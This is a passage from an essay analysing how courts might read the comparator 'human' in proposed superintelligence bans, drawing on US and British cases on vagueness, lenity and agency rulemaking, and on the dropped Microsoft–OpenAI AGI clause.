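| The best person's | The word "capabilities", as well as "superintelligence" | The definition lacks words such as "all" or "best" | No |
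| Humanity's as a whole | The sponsors fear AI that could defeat everyone together | The drafters used "humanity" when they meant everyone | No |

The "any person" reading is the easiest to reject. It would let a prosecutor compare an AI with a small child, and courts avoid absurd results when the law's wording allows it. In *United States v. Kirby* (1868), the Supreme Court refused to apply a law against obstructing the mail to a sheriff who had arrested a mail carrier for murder.

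Everyday grammar supports reading "human" as the typical person. Someone who says that men are taller than women means that the typical man is taller than the typical woman, not that the shortest man is taller than the tallest woman. The U.S. Senate bill S. 2938 also supports this reading, because it gives "decisionmaking, learning, and adaptive behaviors" as examples of the relevant tasks, and everyone does those things, not only experts.

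But both S. 2938 and the summary by Sanders and Casar refer to human "performance and capabilities", and "capabilities" suggests an upper limit. Running 100 metres in under ten seconds is within human capabilities, although almost nobody can do it. Courts try to give every word some effect, so a defence lawyer could argue that an AI has not matched human capabilities until it can do what the most capable people can.

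The title helps the defence too. As Roll Call noted, people generally use "superintelligence" for something beyond human-level AI. Legal scholars use it similarly. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman 2026) describes superintelligence as surpassing human cognition "in every domain". A prosecutor could cite President Trump's rebranding of AI as evidence that the word now covers ordinary systems too, but a judge would probably give one politician's usage little weight.

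A title's effect is harder to determine when the statute defines the term itself. In *Stenberg v. Carhart* (2000), the Supreme Court said that judges must follow an explicit definition even if it differs from the term's ordinary meaning. Yet in *Bond v. United States* (2014), it used the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon" to narrow a very broad definition. Prosecutors had charged a woman under a chemical weapons law for spreading irritants on a romantic rival's door handle and mailbox. The Court was also reluctant to let federal law take over a local assault case, a concern that would not arise with AI. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Court relied partly on the title "Aggravated identity theft" to hold that a man who had overcharged Medicaid had not committed that crime merely because the bill included a patient's name.

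These cases suggest that the word "superintelligence" could influence how a judge reads "human" when its meaning is unclear. They would not help a developer if the definition said "the median adult", because that wording would be clear.

Other parts of a statute can also help. Under S. 2938, officials must prepare options in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise", so its drafters evidently thought it did not exist in September 2025. This counts against any reading that would have covered AI on sale then. It is weaker evidence against a typical-person reading of S. 2938 than it would be for the Sanders–Casar summary, because an AI must also meet the bill's conditions on autonomy and self-modification.

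A judge would give little weight to Sanders's post about a mind "smarter than any human". The Supreme Court said in *NLRB v. SW General* (2017) that speeches by individual legislators during debate are among the least useful guides to a law's meaning. A social media post is weaker evidence than a speech made during debate.

From the text alone, the case for reading "human" as the best person seems slightly stronger than the case for reading it as a typical person, mostly because of the title, but a careful judge could choose either.

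### Vagueness

The Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause bars the federal government from punishing people under a law so vague that they cannot tell what it prohibits, or that officials can enforce it as they please. The classic case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), involved a comparator much like "human". Oklahoma made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality. Employers in any locality paid a range of wages, and the law did not specify which was the minimum. The Supreme Court held the law too vague to enforce.

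*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the strongest modern precedent for the defence. A federal law lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed a serious risk of injury. To apply it, judges had to imagine the "ordinary case" of each crime and estimate how dangerous that was. Justice Scalia, quoting a lower-court judge, asked in his opinion whether they should do this with statistics, a survey, expert evidence, Google or gut instinct. The Court struck the provision down. A judge who had to imagine the ordinary human's score on a reasoning test would face the same question of how to estimate it.

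Prosecutors have good answers. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), which upheld criminal penalties under the main US competition law, Justice Holmes wrote that people often go to prison because they misjudged a matter of degree. *Johnson* itself left alone the many laws under which a jury decides whether someone's actual conduct posed, for example, a "substantial risk". An AI's test results are also real, even if the typical human they are compared with is partly imaginary. The Court also said in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that laws regulating business can be less precise, because companies can take legal advice or ask the regulator what a rule means.

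Judges also prefer to narrow a vague law instead of striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Court limited a fraud law about depriving people of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks, which everyone agreed it covered. The same approach favours the best-person reading, because an AI that outperforms the best human at a task also outperforms the median human and would be illegal under either reading. An AI between the two would be illegal only under the median reading. But the Court in *Skilling* could use decades of earlier decisions to identify the core of the crime, and there are none about superintelligence. A court might decide that choosing a population was Congress's job and refuse to enforce the performance test, though the bill's separate danger test could survive.

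### Lenity

Under the rule of lenity, a court that cannot resolve an ambiguity in a criminal law adopts the reading that favours the defendant. Chief Justice Marshall explained in *United States v. Wiltberger* (1820) that only the legislature can define crimes, so judges should not extend them by guesswork.

*United States v. Santos* (2008) shows how much the rule of lenity can matter. Efrain Santos ran an illegal lottery and used the takings to pay his staff and the winners. A money-laundering law prohibited certain transactions with the "proceeds" of crime but did not define the word. Paying the winners was money laundering if "proceeds" meant receipts, but not if it meant profits, because the payments were expenses. Four justices applied lenity and chose profits, and a fifth agreed on the result for lotteries like this one. Congress responded the next year by defining "proceeds" to include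 gross receipts.

"Human" has the same kind of gap. Reading it to mean more capable people makes fewer AI systems illegal, so a court applying lenity would move the line up from the median towards the best person. On the earlier assumptions, where "most" means six tasks, the invented AI's scores would have to rise by another 4.8 standard deviations before the ban applied. Lenity probably would not move the line further, to humanity as a whole, because it helps only with readings that the text can reasonably support, and the drafters' separate use of "humanity" makes that reading doubtful.

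Even a judge who was sure that "human" meant a typical person might need the rule of lenity to decide which group that person should be typical of. On the earlier estimate, a median lawyer summarises contracts better than 99.75% of adults. If the text did not settle whether to compare a legal AI with lawyers or with all adults, lenity would favour comparing it with lawyers.

Judges disagree about how often lenity should decide a case. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Court required a "grievous ambiguity" before applying lenity, and held that a man with a gun in his truck's glove compartment was "carrying" it. In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the rule should rarely matter because the other methods of interpretation usually give an answer, while Justice Gorsuch wanted judges to use it whenever reasonable doubt remained. A judge who shares Kavanaugh's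 view might never reach lenity if the title had already settled the question. But in this case the title also supports the higher line, so the developer has two arguments for it.

A reading adopted under the rule of lenity would also apply in civil cases, because *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004) requires a law with both criminal and civil uses to have the same meaning in each. If lenity led a court to set the line above the median human in a prosecution, the government could not rely on the median in a civil suit to shut a model down.

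### What the developer knew

When a criminal law does not specify a state of mind, US courts usually require prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle that could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun under federal law. Harold Staples said it had never done so in his possession. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically, partly because many people own guns lawfully and the penalty was up to ten years in prison.

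The equivalent for AI is knowledge of what the model can do. A developer who had no idea that a model could outperform people at most tasks would have a defence under *Staples*. A developer who had seen the scores but thought that "human" meant the best human probably would not, because misreading the word is a mistake about the law, and such mistakes rarely excuse anyone.

The Sanders–Casar bill reportedly covers recklessness as well, so prosecutors would not need to prove full knowledge.

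A state-of-mind requirement does not directly favour any of the four readings. It may help prosecutors defend a low line, since in *Hoffman Estates* the Court said that requiring knowledge can make a vague law fairer. If the line were the best human in the world, the requirement would make prosecution harder. Few tests measure the best human at anything, so it would be difficult to prove that a developer knew its model had overtaken that person on most tasks.

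### A test set by regulation

Congress could avoid much of this by having an agency choose the population and the tests. Developers would then know the figure in advance, which would answer most of the vagueness objection. Courts would uphold the agency's choice only if Congress had authorized the agency to make it.

Until 2024, *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) generally required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that rule, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. When a statute gives an agency the power to define a term or fill in details, courts must respect that, and they check that the agency stayed within its power and explained its decision properly.

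| What Congress writes | Who chooses the humans |
|---|---|
| "Human cognitive performance", plus a general power to make rules | The court, which may find the agency's view persuasive |
| "Human cognitive performance, as the Department defines it by regulation" | The Department, within limits that the court enforces |
| A named population, tests and a score, as in the earlier sample clause | Congress |

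Agencies had less room to interpret criminal laws even before *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court said in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that interpreting those laws is a job for courts, not the government. The federal firearms agency later ruled that a semi-automatic rifle with a bump stock, which lets it fire almost as fast as a machine gun, was a machine gun. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), decided two weeks before *Loper Bright*, the Court read the legal definition for itself and disagreed. A court could likewise reject an AI department's announcement that "human" meant the median adult.

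Expressly authorizing a department to define "human" would be safer. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the Attorney General to add drugs temporarily to the list of illegal substances because Congress had set out when he could do so. A statute that let a department set the human comparator would need to give similar guidance, such as requiring a level at which AI might escape control. The department might then choose a line near the median or near the best humans, and judges could not reject it merely because they preferred another. Once the regulation was clear, the rule of lenity would rarely apply.

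Published accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill describe a general power. Roll Call reports that the new department would write rules for AI development with advice from a scientific board. That power does not obviously let the department redefine what the permanent ban covers. If the department used it to outlaw AI that matches the median human, companies could cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which requires Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic importance.

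S. 2938 leaves more control with Congress. It lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of "advanced artificial intelligence system", the bill's category based on computing power, but the change takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution. The bill has no such procedure for its definition of superintelligence. Requiring a vote on each change would make the definition very likely to survive a court challenge, but it would be out of date whenever Congress was slow to act.

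### How British courts would differ

A British court would start in much the same way, with the words in their context and the purpose of the Act. If the Act defines a term, the court could also use the term's ordinary meaning to help interpret the definition, as the House of Lords said in *Birmingham City Council v Walker* (2007), a housing case.

A law's purpose could lead a British judge to set a lower threshold. In *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003), the House of Lords held that a 1990 Act covered cloned embryos. The Act defined an embryo partly by fertilisation, which cloning does not involve, but the judges found that Parliament had plainly meant to regulate all human embryos created outside the body. ControlAI's draft has a purpose clause that calls for "effective prevention" of superintelligence. If a law had such a clause but left "human" undefined, prosecutors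 could argue that a ban would prevent nothing if it applied only once AI had overtaken everyone. The defence would answer that the draft's rules on precursors already apply before that point.

Britain also has a counterpart to lenity. In *Tuck & Sons v Priester* (1887), the Court of Appeal said that if a reasonable interpretation avoids a penalty, judges must adopt it. Modern courts treat this as one consideration among several, so it may help a developer less than the law's purpose helps the prosecution. Unlike American judges, British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they can interpret the Act narrowly or declare that it conflicts with the right not to be punished without clear law, but Parliament decides whether to change it.

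Under *Pepper v Hart* (1993), judges may also consult what a bill's promoter told Parliament if the text is ambiguous and the statement is clear. A promoter who wanted the threshold set above the best humans could therefore make that reading more likely by saying so during the debate.

A court would not need any of this to interpret ControlAI's own definition, which uses "human" in the phrase "relevant human authorities" and then lists those authorities. The court might struggle to decide whether an AI could defeat the police, but it could tell from the list whom "human" refers to.

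### The contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried to make legal rights depend on whether AGI exists. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the plan was for it to sell OpenAI's "pre-AGI" technologies. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a commercial agreement, and that the companies later reportedly replaced it with a $100 billion profit test.

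The October 2025 revision sent any claim of AGI to an expert panel. According to Microsoft (2025), its share of OpenAI's revenue would continue until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Meanwhile, Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI itself, but only up to a limit on computing power. Even with an expert panel, then, the contract used computing power to set the limit that engineers had to follow day to day.

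The clause lasted six more months. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. On 27 April, they amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence to the models continues through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

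Neither announcement mentions AGI or the panel. Willison inferred from the new wording that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it is gone. Brockman said in September that AGI no longer triggers anything in the contract, which supports both accounts. OpenAI never publicly declared AGI while the clause was in force, so the panel apparently never had to decide how to recognise it.

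Courts have not decided either. Elon Musk's litigation against OpenAI, which included the claim that GPT-4 was a form of AGI, went to trial over the company's change from a non-profit to a for-profit business. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury rejected the case in May after two hours because Musk had sued too late, and that it did not rule on the merits.

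Microsoft and OpenAI could replace a hard question with dates and a cap on payments because they were only dividing money. A ban on superintelligence cannot simply expire on a set date, so its drafters may want to use the expert panel instead. In a US criminal trial, however, the panel could not make the final decision on whether a model had crossed the legal threshold. The model's ability would be an element of the crime, and *United States v. Gaudin* (1995) confirms that a jury must decide every element.

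Congress could avoid this problem by making it a crime to operate any model that a panel had tested and listed as too capable, much as the Attorney General lists drugs. The jury would then decide only whether the model was on the list and whether the defendant had operated it. Developers would have clear notice, but the panel could not list a model until somebody had built it.
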